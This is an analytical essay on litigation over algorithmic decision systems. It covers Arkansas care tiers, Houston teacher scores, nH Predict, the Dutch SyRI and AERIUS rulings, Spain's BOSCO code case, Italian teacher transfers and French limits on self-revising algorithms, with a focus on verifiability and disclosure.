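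The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the department in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline, but faulted it for unilaterally delaying the launch, not for its choice of tool. The plaintiffs' lawyers had been part of the group that evaluated the SIS-A, and apparently no one in the group had foreseen the problem with the manual. Idaho was still selecting a replacement in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). An agency can evidently lose its tool over disclosure, which is a good reason to settle disclosure terms before signing the contract.

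### Arkansas's care tiers

Arkansas lost on narrower grounds. Nurses there had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began setting hours with the Resource Utilization Groups method. Nurses asked about 280 questions, and an algorithm used the answers to sort people into tiers. Each tier carried a fixed number of hours, which the nurse could no longer adjust, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The Verge reported that the weekly allowance of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, fell from 56 hours, then the maximum, to 32.

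Seven people sued in January 2017. They alleged that their home-care hours had been cut by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the first appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Some said they had gone without food or remained in soiled clothing.

The dispute revealed errors. The blog post *The People vs Artificial Intelligence* reports that the code did not account for a cerebral palsy diagnosis for nearly two years. The Verge reported that a software vendor had also installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, reports that small changes in the answers could produce very different results. Tiers make this more likely, because one changed answer can move a person who is near a boundary by the whole gap between two tiers.

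The courts decided the case on an Arkansas statute that requires agencies to give public notice of proposed rules, rather than on any of these errors. The state had announced that it was renewing and combining two care schemes, but the plaintiffs said its notice had not mentioned the new way of allocating hours. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs because they had shown they were likely to win. In May 2018 the trial court ruled that the notice had not disclosed the nature and significance of the change, and barred the method across the state until the department adopted it properly.

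This was an efficient argument for lawyers trying to stop the cuts, because a judge can compare a notice with a statute without hearing experts argue over an algorithm. The ruling also covered the whole scheme, which served 8,800 people according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. But the state could fix the defect by publishing a better notice. It issued a new rule that took effect in October 2018, and the trial court lifted the injunction. The Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the state's appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The litigation established that the state must tell the public about a new method before it takes effect, but it gave Dobbs no right to learn why she had received 32 hours. A properly announced rule could also have contained the same coding errors.

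Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system, thought Arkansas had introduced it badly. He had advised states to protect existing recipients or adjust their care gradually, and to give people some room to alter the results. But he did not accept that recipients need to understand the algorithm. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said in a Verge report, which the University of Michigan excerpted as *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The argument is that a complex method backed by studies can share out limited care better than a simple one. That may well be true, but studies of a method do not show that a vendor has installed it correctly, and the Arkansas version had left out diagnoses that mattered.

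Other states are adopting similar tools. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (September 2026) reported that an algorithm called InterRAI had cut funding for almost 900 Nebraskans. Ohio and Indiana were introducing it too. The algorithm shares its name with the research network behind the Arkansas system.

### Houston's teacher scores

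In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered whether teachers could lose their jobs over scores that they had no means of recalculating. The district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress in tests. The software company SAS produced the scores with a system called EVAAS. In outline, it compared the growth of a teacher's pupils with average growth across the state, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

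teacher's index = (pupils' growth − average growth) / standard error

Suppose two teachers' classes both fall 3 points short of average growth. If the standard error is 1 for the first teacher and 3 for the second, dividing the shortfall by the standard error gives indexes of −3 and −1. The first teacher gets a worse rating for the same shortfall because the evidence of it is stronger. The district used the index to place teachers in five bands, from well above average to well below.

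SAS kept its equations, source code and decision rules secret, and the district did not calculate the scores itself. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but told teachers it would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The possible change to other scores troubled the judge more than the cost. If each score depends on all the others, a teacher needs the data behind all of them to verify her own. Checking her own pupils' results, as Loomis could check his own criminal history, would not be enough.

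Under earlier decisions of the regional appeals court, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. The same court had also ruled for air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the results retested because the laboratory had destroyed the samples. A teacher rated by a score that nobody outside SAS can recompute is in much the same position.

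The judge denied the district's request for summary judgment on this claim, finding that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The claim could then go to trial, but the teachers had not yet won. The judge did not order SAS to disclose its trade secrets, reasoning that if the policy violated due process, the proper remedy would be to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. The New Jersey court in *Pickett* instead ordered confidential access to the code.

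The teachers' challenge to the accuracy of the scores failed. They relied on substantive due process, a doctrine that forbids arbitrary government action even when the procedure is fair. A policy like this one needs only a rational basis, and the judge held that even a blunt tool could meet that standard. Houston teachers had a good claim to check whether SAS had applied its formula correctly, but not to demand proof that the formula measures good teaching. The Idaho plaintiffs had more success challenging their tool's reliability, probably because state staff had conceded that it failed many people and that nobody had tested it adequately.

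The parties settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remain unverifiable. For teachers on fixed-term or probationary contracts, the promise covered dismissal during the contract, so the district can apparently still consider the scores when deciding whether to renew. The district also agreed to consult a panel that included union members about its appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Because the case never reached trial, no court decided how much access would have made the scores verifiable.

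### Private insurers and nH Predict

Due process generally does not bind private insurers, so their customers need another legal basis to sue. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, relies mainly on contract law. It concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide public health insurance to older and disabled Americans. Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle, and his estate alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy.

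The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict override doctors. The program assesses a patient's mobility and cognitive capacity, then predicts their care needs, length of stay and discharge date, according to a summary by Longreads. UnitedHealth says the program guides care and does not make coverage decisions.

The complaint alleges a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90%. The figures still suggest that appeals correct very few of the mistakes.

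In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. The judge could examine whether the company had kept that promise without deciding whether Medicare should have covered the care. Accuracy matters less here than it did in the Idaho case, because if the company promised that a physician would decide, handing the decision to nH Predict would break the promise even if the program were usually right.

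The February 2025 ruling allowed the surviving claims against UnitedHealth to proceed towards discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. It did not order the company to disclose how nH Predict works, give patients fuller reasons or validate the program. Discovery could reveal how closely staff followed the predictions. But the process is for the litigants, and companies commonly obtain protective orders over commercial material, so a patient who later receives a denial may learn nothing from it.

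Regulators can act earlier. Casey Ross, who investigated these programs for the health news outlet STAT, told Marketplace that Medicare had responded by barring insurers from using their own proprietary algorithms to make such decisions and requiring human involvement. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, wants regulators to go further and require safety checks before insurers use software to approve, deny or shorten care, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026). The case for advance checks is strongest when patients have little time left. A New York hospice executive told Ross and Herman that patients expected to die within three months faced a denial and appeals process that could take up to two and a half years.

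## The SyRI ruling on a Dutch fraud-detection system

The Dutch government used a fraud-detection system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) to search the records of whole neighbourhoods, and officials did not have to tell residents when it flagged them. By contrast, the home-care recipients and teachers in the American cases knew that a formula had affected them, because they had received a smaller budget or a poor rating. A coalition of civil society groups challenged the legislation behind SyRI, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled in their favour, largely because nobody outside the government, including the judges, could verify how the system worked.

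### From public records to a risk report

Dutch officials had been matching records for years. In 2005, for example, they used water consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. SyRI got its own legal basis in 2014, despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020).

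The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how a project worked:

1. Two or more public bodies formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI. They could include municipalities, the tax authority, the benefit agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate. Their request had to name the data, the risk indicators and the risk model.
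2. A steering group advised the minister, who announced the project in the Government Gazette.
3. A foundation that handles data for the benefits system merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Its software compared the coded records with the risk model and marked potential hits. The foundation then decoded those records and passed them on.
4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the decoded records, removed false positives and chose the people or companies worth investigating. The minister sent a risk report on each one to the alliance.
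5. The alliance members reported back on what they had found, and the inspectorate could adjust the model in response.

The alliance could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. Health insurance data was limited to whether someone had insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out.

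The State told the court in outline how the model scored people. Each risk indicator carried points, and a case became a potential hit only if its total reached a cut-off:

score = (points for indicator 1) + (points for indicator 2) + …

One example given to parliament was a person with several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood who registers several vehicles in a short time. Suppose the garages add 4 points, the vehicles add 3 and the cut-off is 6. The person scores 7 and becomes a potential hit. If the vehicles really belong to someone with the same name, correcting the record lowers the score to 4, below the cut-off. But to show that the mistake matters, the person needs to know the points and the cut-off. Loomis had the same difficulty because the weights in COMPAS were secret.

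The State also explained that an indicator earned more points the less likely it was to occur. This needs justification, because rarity is not evidence of fraud. Suppose one resident in 1,000 has three garages, and 5% of those residents commit benefit fraud, the same share as everyone else. Having three garages would then earn many points but would not help predict fraud. The State said the inspectorate had validated its model and verified in practice that the indicators pointed to fraud, but it gave the court no way to check either claim.

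A risk report could lead to an investigation, but it was not a finding of fraud, and no authority could impose a penalty based on it alone. Reports could stay in a register for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could request them. The government had started five projects under the new legislation, all in what officials called problem districts. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, cite a Dutch newspaper's report that SyRI had not uncovered any cases of fraud.

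### What the State withheld

The State refused to disclose the risk model, the indicators, the cut-off values or the data used in particular projects. It argued that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

This left the two sides disagreeing about what SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning, in which software finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. The State described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts and looked for discrepancies. The Council of State, in its role as adviser on legislation, had placed SyRI close to self-learning systems. The court said it could not assess the State's description because the State had provided no objectively verifiable information to support it.

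The judges distinguished what officials were doing from what the legislation allowed. They accepted ministers' statements to parliament that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time, but noted that the legal definition of a risk model did not exclude those methods and that officials could revise the model or develop new ones. They judged the legislation with that possibility in mind. A court can do this when it reviews a law, but it would not help a person contesting a particular risk report, who needs to know which model produced it.

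The State's worry about evasion has some force. Someone who learns that the model counts garages can rent the next one in a cousin's name. But this is a reason to keep the indicators from the public, and a weaker reason to keep validation results from a court. (Confidential disclosure is awkward in a civil case, since what the judges see normally goes to the other side as well.)

### The fair balance

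The Hague District Court left open whether SyRI was "in accordance with the law", the first part of the Article 8 test. It thought the legislation failed anyway, because the intrusion was not "necessary in a democratic society".

The State won the argument about its aim. The claimants agreed that social security is a pillar of Dutch society, and the court reasoned that social security can work only if people claim only the benefits they are entitled to. The State put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody contested the figures. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court answered that a government can show a pressing social need for a measure without proving in advance that it will be effective.

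The court then asked whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life. It held that a state using new technology has a "special responsibility" to get this balance right, a principle it took from a European Court of Human Rights judgment on police DNA records. It also interpreted Article 8 in light of three principles of EU data protection law: transparency, using data only for specified purposes, and using no more data than necessary.

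Most of the court's reasoning concerns transparency, which it said at paragraph 6.91 matters "in the interest of verifiability". People who were the subject of a risk report could hardly defend themselves without knowing how the model had arrived at it. Transparency also mattered to people without a report, because they could not otherwise check whether officials had been right to process their data.

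Many people whose data officials processed would not have known that there was anything to check. The legislation required a notice in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether the register held a risk report about them, but officials did not have to inform the people whose data they processed or those they reported. Municipalities had a model letter for residents but did not have to send it. People heard about a risk report only if an investigation followed. The court concluded that a report significantly affected a person's private life even if nothing came of it. It did not decide whether a report was also an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which Dutch courts later had to apply to drivers blocked by Uber.

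Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The claimants argued that if officials look for fraud only in poor districts, they will find it there, and the findings will seem to confirm that those districts are the problem. The court found a risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for example about low income or an immigrant background. It did not find that the system had discriminated against anyone, nor did it think that choosing poor districts was always disproportionate. But without access to the indicators and the model, it could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to address the risk of bias. Analysts checked each potential hit, but this did not reassure the court, because how they made their final selection was also secret.

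The amount of data was a separate problem, which publishing the risk model would not have solved. Each public body decided whether its own files were necessary for a project, and nobody independent considered the combined effect of linking them. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

The State had to justify the intrusion, so anything it left unexplained counted against it. In *Loomis*, the court responded to similar uncertainty about COMPAS only by requiring a written warning.

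### What the court struck down

The court declared that the rules on using SyRI had no binding force because they violated Article 8. These rules were Section 65 of the Dutch act on work and income agencies and the chapter of the decree that implemented it. The declaration applied only to the four successful organisations and the people whose interests they represent, but one of the organisations, Privacy First, represents everyone in the Netherlands on privacy. Section 64, which lets public bodies share data to fight fraud, remained in force.

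The judges did not find that any individual's score was wrong. They refused to order the State to publish the models from two projects, saying that people could seek them through an administrative court and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the State to hand them over. They also rejected a request to destroy all the data collected for SyRI.

The court objected that the legislation offered neither insight into the indicators and the model nor other legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy. It did not say that every risk model must be public, so a government could try to keep its indicators secret and have an independent body inspect and test them before each project. It is hard to know whether this would pass, because the judges did not say what would be sufficient. But officials cannot lawfully use a system unless there is some way to verify it. This requirement is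 not limited to machine learning, since the court applied it to a system that it assumed did not use any, although a University of Antwerp summary presents verifiability as the lesson for tax authorities that adopt machine-learning algorithms.

The court ruled that two writers who had joined the case could not bring claims because they had not shown a concrete connection between SyRI and their own lives. Few individuals could have shown one, because officials did not have to tell people that their data had gone into the system. The challenge still succeeded because Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest.

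### AERIUS and the duty to publish

Another Dutch court had already gone further on disclosure in May 2017. The Council of State, acting as an administrative court, considered permits for farms whose nitrogen emissions could damage protected nature reserves (Raad van State, 2017). Authorities had to use a software package called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would deposit on each reserve and whether a national programme still had room for that amount.

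AERIUS was much more open than SyRI. Anyone could use it on a public website, which also had 190 factsheets about its methods and data. The judges still thought that a decision based on AERIUS could seem to come from a "black box" to someone contesting a permit, because that person could not check the basis for the decision. That would put them at an unfair disadvantage in court.

The ministers responsible therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, quotes the purpose: people must be able to assess this material themselves, or have an expert do it, and dispute it with reasons, and judges must be able to review the resulting decisions. Among the gaps that the court identified were:

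- the basis for the percentages of farms that AERIUS assumed would close;
- the calculations behind an exemption for projects that add less than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year;
- how much voluntary agreements with livestock farmers on feed and management contributed to the predicted fall in nitrogen.

A neighbour could run the calculator and get the same answer as the authority without learning any of this. If too few farms close, the programme will have allocated room that does not exist, even if the arithmetic is correct.

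Benhadi traces the duty to earlier disputes over noise. In a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen, the minister argued that the objectors' expert could have made an appointment to see the data. The court required the authority to attach the data to its report without being asked. If the files were too large, it had to make them available digitally or, failing that, say where people could inspect them. Benhadi adds that how a program handles its inputs matters as much as the inputs. In a 2014 case, someone had entered a noise correction that the rules did not allow, but this did not affect the result because the software ignored it.

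The AERIUS rule would not apply straightforwardly to fraud detection. A farmer who changes a plan to get a lower figure will usually emit less nitrogen, which is the aim of the programme, but someone who learns what signs a fraud model looks for may just hide those signs better. There is a stronger case for publishing how the authority established that its indicators predict fraud. That evidence corresponds to the assumptions in AERIUS, and the authority could release much of it without revealing the cut-off.

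### Critics and the law that followed

Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had submitted a brief criticising SyRI and called the ruling a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, however, found it somewhat disappointing that the court had accepted fraud detection as a pressing social need.

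Appelman and colleagues worry that the focus on transparency distracts from whether the government should be treating people this way at all. They note that the court dealt with discrimination as part of the right to privacy instead of applying the Convention's separate ban on discrimination, which could suggest that disclosure is enough to fix discrimination. They seem right that the ruling leaves the larger question open. If the State had published a well-tested model, the court would still have objected to the lack of independent review, but it would also have had to decide whether searching only poor districts was fair.

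They also think the court went too far in using the GDPR's principles to interpret Article 8. EU law may protect privacy more strongly than the Convention does, but that does not mean the Convention requires the same protection. The court gave little justification for its approach, and it could have applied the GDPR directly. The choice may limit the ruling's influence in countries outside the EU that have signed the Convention.

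The Dutch government soon proposed a broader law on data sharing, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which opponents called "Super SyRI". The Senate approved it in June 2024 and it took effect on 1 March 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists the four partnerships it covers, which deal with organised crime, financial crime, hidden assets, and complex care and safety cases. None is listed as dealing with welfare fraud, so the law is not a direct replacement for SyRI.

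The government can add other partnerships by decree. Appelman and colleagues objected in 2021 that this could extend the act to welfare and would bypass a full debate in parliament. An amendment in the Staatsblad (2024), the official bulletin of laws, allows a decree only when the government cannot wait for a statute, and requires it to then send parliament a bill as soon as possible. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, Jesse Six Dijkstra supported the amendment but warned that the act itself risked repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

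Unlike the SyRI legislation, the new act requires officials to notify people when the partnerships exchange their data. The act allows exceptions, and the trade publication Computable reported that the justice minister had to reassure senators that these would not become the norm.

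## Rulings on source code and intelligible rules in Spain, Italy and France

In September 2025, Spain's supreme court ordered the government to release source code, which neither of the Dutch courts had done. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) concerns BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Judges in Italy and France had by then asked instead whether an authority can explain in ordinary language the rule its software applies. An authority could meet one demand without meeting the other, by releasing thousands of lines of code that no applicant can read or by clearly describing a rule that the code does not follow.

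### How BOSCO decides

The discount is for households that Spanish regulations class as vulnerable, and people apply for it through their electricity supplier. According to the Tribunal Supremo (2025), the supplier enters the details of the applicant and the household into BOSCO, a program the energy ministry introduced in November 2017. BOSCO checks these details against government records and returns a green flag, a red flag or a message that it could not complete the check. The supplier has to follow the result.

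A red flag comes without reasons. Withholding them from the supplier is sensible, since it has no need to know a customer's income or whether she is a victim of gender violence. But the ministry gave applicants no other way to get the reasons, so someone who disagrees can complain to the consumer authorities but won't know which condition she failed.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked the ministry in September 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that showed how it worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, the regulator for access to public information, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the regulator thought was protected by copyright. The ministry then supplied a "functional analysis" of what the program does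 and a set of test cases listing types of applicant and how the program would respond to each. Both documents are in the case archive on Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

Civio said the program refused the discount to eligible widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. It found both errors without seeing the code, and wanted to inspect the code for others.

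### Two refusals

A judge rejected Civio's claim in December 2021, and the National Court rejected its appeal in April 2024. Both accepted that copyright protected the code, and both accepted the government's evidence on security. An official in charge of the system had warned that attackers could study the code for "zero-day" flaws, which defenders do not yet know about. They might then read or alter records of applicants' income, disabilities or experience of gender violence, and reach other databases. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlighted the official's further warning that attackers could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

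The courts also thought Civio did not need the code, because the conditions for the discount are in published regulations. An applicant who has been refused can prove that she meets them without having to prove that the program malfunctioned. This is a good argument for someone who knows the regulations and has her papers in order, but it doesn't help people who assume the red flag was correct.

The first judge also reasoned that the two documents showed the program working properly, so Civio's allegations of error had no basis. This does not follow, because a functional analysis describes what the programmers meant to write and would not show a mistake in the code.

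### Why the Tribunal Supremo ordered access

The Tribunal Supremo agreed with the government that BOSCO is a computer program and not a regulation, so copyright applies to it. But under Spain's transparency law, a protected interest does not automatically justify refusing access, and the authority has to show that refusal is justified and proportionate in the particular case. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose carries little weight when the state wrote the program itself for a public task and is not selling it.

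The judges could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried security risks, but they objected that the National Court had never weighed those risks against anything. The government's cybersecurity experts had written that releasing code makes the vulnerabilities of *any* application more severe. If that justified refusing disclosure, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program, and the legislature had not created such an exception. The judges added that the code contains no personal data, that outside scrutiny can also find flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

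This reasoning is sound as law, but the judges dealt with the facts rather quickly. They described the risks as poorly specified and confined to one narrow program, although the lower courts had accepted that a flaw in BOSCO might expose tax and social security records. Perhaps a better argument is that a system that is safe only while nobody reads its code is already insecure. The judges came close to making this argument when they said that designers can usually foresee such risks and build in protection.

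The judges stressed, in favour of access, that BOSCO affects poor households, that it refuses people without giving reasons, and that an error in an automated system recurs in every similar case. No independent authority checked that such programs worked correctly. A functional description from the ministry was not enough, because nobody could use it to verify that the code matched the law.

In 2024 the Transparency Council started to favour access to algorithms, and it later stopped defending its 2019 decision on BOSCO. The Spanish data protection authority decided in November 2024 that BOSCO makes solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Tribunal Supremo noted, however, that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic involved differs from a duty to provide source code. Civio won under the law on public information, which anyone can use, whether or not they have been refused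 a discount.

### The limits of the ruling, and the wait for the code

The court ordered the ministry to give Civio the code. It held that access to government code may sometimes be necessary, not that all such code must be public. Several of its reasons might not apply in other cases. A company that licenses software to a ministry does have a market to protect. An authority that gave full reasons for each refusal, or submitted its program to an independent inspector, would have a better case for keeping the code private.

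The judges suggested that the ministry could give Civio access to the code and still protect its copyright by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or by requiring confidentiality, much as the New Jersey court in *Pickett* ordered for TrueAllele. They gave these as examples and did not include them in the order, so it is unclear how far the ministry may insist on them. The ruling also does not change individual refusals or require the ministry to start giving applicants reasons.

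By the end of 2025 the ministry had not delivered the code, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*. Enforcing the ruling was one of the group's aims for 2026. Civio also counted 324 transparency rulings since 2015 that central government bodies had not obeyed, so the delay is not unusual.

### Italy's teachers and the rule behind the formula

The Italian cases began with teachers who could not understand the posts a program had assigned them. Italy's education ministry had hired large numbers of teachers under a 2015 law and used software to place them. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on this twice in 2019. Judgment 2270, issued in April, concerned the automatic assignment of posts to new recruits (Nicotra and Varone, 2019). According to *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (Desantis, 2019), the court treated the rule inside the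 software as a "computerised administrative act" that people must be able to know. The Spanish court, by contrast, declined to call BOSCO an administrative act.

The second judgment, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), concerned a national round of teacher transfers in 2016. The software had moved some teachers to more distant provinces even though there were free posts in the ones they had asked for. The ministry replied that the algorithm was simply the ministry's own directives in mathematical form. The judges answered that the ministry had assumed the program operated lawfully, when it had to demonstrate this and explain it in technical terms.

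They required the algorithm to be "knowable" in every respect, which covers:

- who wrote it;
- the procedure used to develop it;
- how it reaches a decision, including the priorities it applies;
- which data it treats as relevant.

An authority must also explain the formula by translating it into the legal rule behind it. The judges wanted people to be able to check that the program's criteria and results complied with the law, and courts to be able to review them.

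Suppose a teacher with 60 points asks for a post in Cosenza, and the program gives it to a colleague with 40. The code sorts applicants by hiring phase and then by points. A programmer could explain this to her, but she still would not know whether it was allowed. Translated into a legal rule, this step might read, "Teachers hired in earlier phases choose first, however many points they have, under this article of the transfer order." Her lawyer could then argue that the article does not contain this rule, or that the article treats later recruits unfairly. A judge could decide either question without reading any code.

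The list also includes choices that the code would not reveal, such as someone's decisions that points should come second and that distance from home should not count. Any record of those decisions and who made them would be in the project's files. The Italian judges rejected the idea that such choices become neutral when a machine carries them out.

The judges gave no weight to commercial secrecy. In their view, a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. This is much stricter than the position in Wisconsin, where Northpointe kept its weights secret, and stricter than the Spanish balancing test. The judges could be this strict because they were reviewing the ministry's decision and did not have to order a company to hand anything over.

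In the April case the teachers had proved specific breaches of the law. In December the court held that it was impossible to understand how the program had assigned the posts, and that this defect alone was enough to invalidate the procedure. The Hague District Court reasoned similarly about SyRI two months later.

The Council of State upheld the judgment in the teachers' favour, but on different grounds. The lower court had objected to leaving the transfers to an algorithm at all. The Council of State thought automation should generally be encouraged for repetitive decisions based on objective criteria, and saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions. It required that the authority be able to verify the results and answer for them and, citing *Loomis*, that a human be able to overrule the program.

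The ruling does not mention source code or specify how detailed the translation must be. It also did not result in a translation for these teachers. The ministry had already carried out the lower court's judgment to their satisfaction, so they apparently got what they had asked for without learning why the program had turned them down.

### France's limit on rules that change themselves

A 2018 French data protection law allowed public authorities to base more individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The Constitutional Council, which checks whether legislation complies with the constitution, reviewed the law before any official had used this power. A group of senators argued that authorities would end up handing their rule-making power to self-learning software.

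In decision 2018-765 DC, of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the provision, on the understanding that the program applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. It relied on several safeguards:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must communicate the algorithm's main characteristics to the person on request.
- If the person asks the authority to reconsider, it may not rely on the algorithm alone the second time.
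- The program may not use sensitive data.
- The authority must have enough control over the program and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case.

The Council concluded from the last safeguard that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

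Suppose a grants office uses a program that retrains itself every month on recent awards. A student whose parents earn €20,000 would qualify in March but not in April, because the program has lowered its income limit to €18,000. The office could perhaps reconstruct what happened, but no official decided to lower the limit, so the office has no rule to cite or defend.

The prohibition does not cover a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because such a model does not revise its own rules. A model that retrains every month might also be acceptable if officials examine and approve each version. It would still have to meet the duty to explain, which is probably the harder test, because officials can approve a new version without understanding why it treats one applicant differently from another. The prohibition applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision.

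The Council also ruled that an authority may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if it cannot communicate how the algorithm works without harming a protected interest such as public security. The authority can keep the algorithm's workings secret if a person makes the decision.

Under French rules from 2017, a person subject to an algorithmic decision can ask how far the algorithm contributed to it, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and any weights were applied to their case, and which operations it performed. This information explains the individual decision, and none of it requires source code.

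### Whether code answers an applicant's question

An applicant refused by BOSCO wants to know why and whether the refusal was a mistake. How much the source code would help her depends on where the mistake is.

| What went wrong | Would reading the code reveal it? | What else might reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules in the program leave out people whom the law includes | Yes | A precise functional description |
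| The code does not do what its description says | Yes | Running test cases through the live program |
| The applicant's record is wrong | No | A copy of the record, and the condition she failed |
| A trained model has learned a bad pattern | Rarely | Running it on many cases with known answers |

Suppose the regulation gives the discount to anyone on a minimum pension, and the program contains this rule:

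approve if (pension type = "retirement") and (income ≤ limit)

A lawyer and a programmer reading it together would notice that widows' pensions are missing. They would find the mistake for every widow at once, without needing anyone's personal data.

Even if BOSCO's code applies the rule correctly, it can wrongly refuse a widow whose tax record still attributes her late husband's salary to her. To find this mistake, she needs the income figure that BOSCO used. The EU's highest court had already held, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that handing over an algorithm does not count as explaining a decision.

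One sentence would be more useful to her than the whole program: "Refused because your recorded income of €14,000 is above the limit of €12,000." It should take little work to produce, since a program that applies fixed conditions has to test each of them anyway, and BOSCO already gives a reason when it cannot complete a check. The ministry could send the sentence directly to the applicant without the supplier seeing it. Access to the code mainly helps groups like Civio, which look for faults on behalf of people who will not read the code themselves.

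With a trained model, even Civio would learn much less from the code. Both kinds of program can be written as:

result = *f*(*x*, *w*)

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *f* is the code and *w* is a set of numbers the code uses. In a program like BOSCO, *f* contains the conditions from the regulation, and *w* is a handful of limits that anyone can compare with the published ones. In a neural network, *f* is a general procedure for multiplying and adding, and it might look much the same in a program that scores benefit claims as in one that recognises cats. Training sets the weights *w*, which may number in the millions or far more. A reader can't learn how the program treats widows from any line of the code, or usually from any single weight.

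A model's size affects how intelligible it is more than whether its weights came from training. A formula with five weights, like the COMPAS violence scale, is readable once someone publishes the weights. With a large model, an expert who has the code, the weights and some realistic data can still run it, change one input at a time and see how the results change. That may yield good validation evidence and some counterfactuals, but it will not yield the translation into an intelligible rule that the Italian court required. The authority could say who built the model, what data it was trained on and what it was built to predict, but there may be no rule short enough to state and compare with the law.

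### Whether to publish it

The case for publishing source code is strongest for programs that apply fixed legal conditions. The conditions are already public, so there is little reason to worry that people will game the system, a concern the Dutch government raised about SyRI. Errors affect many people who will not complain, and publication lets anyone look for them without first being refused, hiring a lawyer and waiting seven years. It also gives the programmers a reason to be careful.

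Security is the best argument against publishing source code. BOSCO connects to databases that hold some of the Spanish state's most sensitive data about people, and a security flaw might do more harm than a wrongly refused discount. Copyright is a weak argument when the state wrote the software itself, though it is stronger when the software was bought. Publishing also takes staff time, and if an agency can't do both, that time would often be better spent giving applicants proper reasons.

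Civio asked that, if it could not have all the source code, it at least be given the part that makes the decision, so that it could compare the parameters with the law. The government replied that its security objections covered the whole application. The Tribunal Supremo did not have to settle the point because it granted full access. Where engineers can separate the eligibility rules from the code that handles logins and database connections, publishing only the rules would be a compromise that provides most of the benefit with much less risk.

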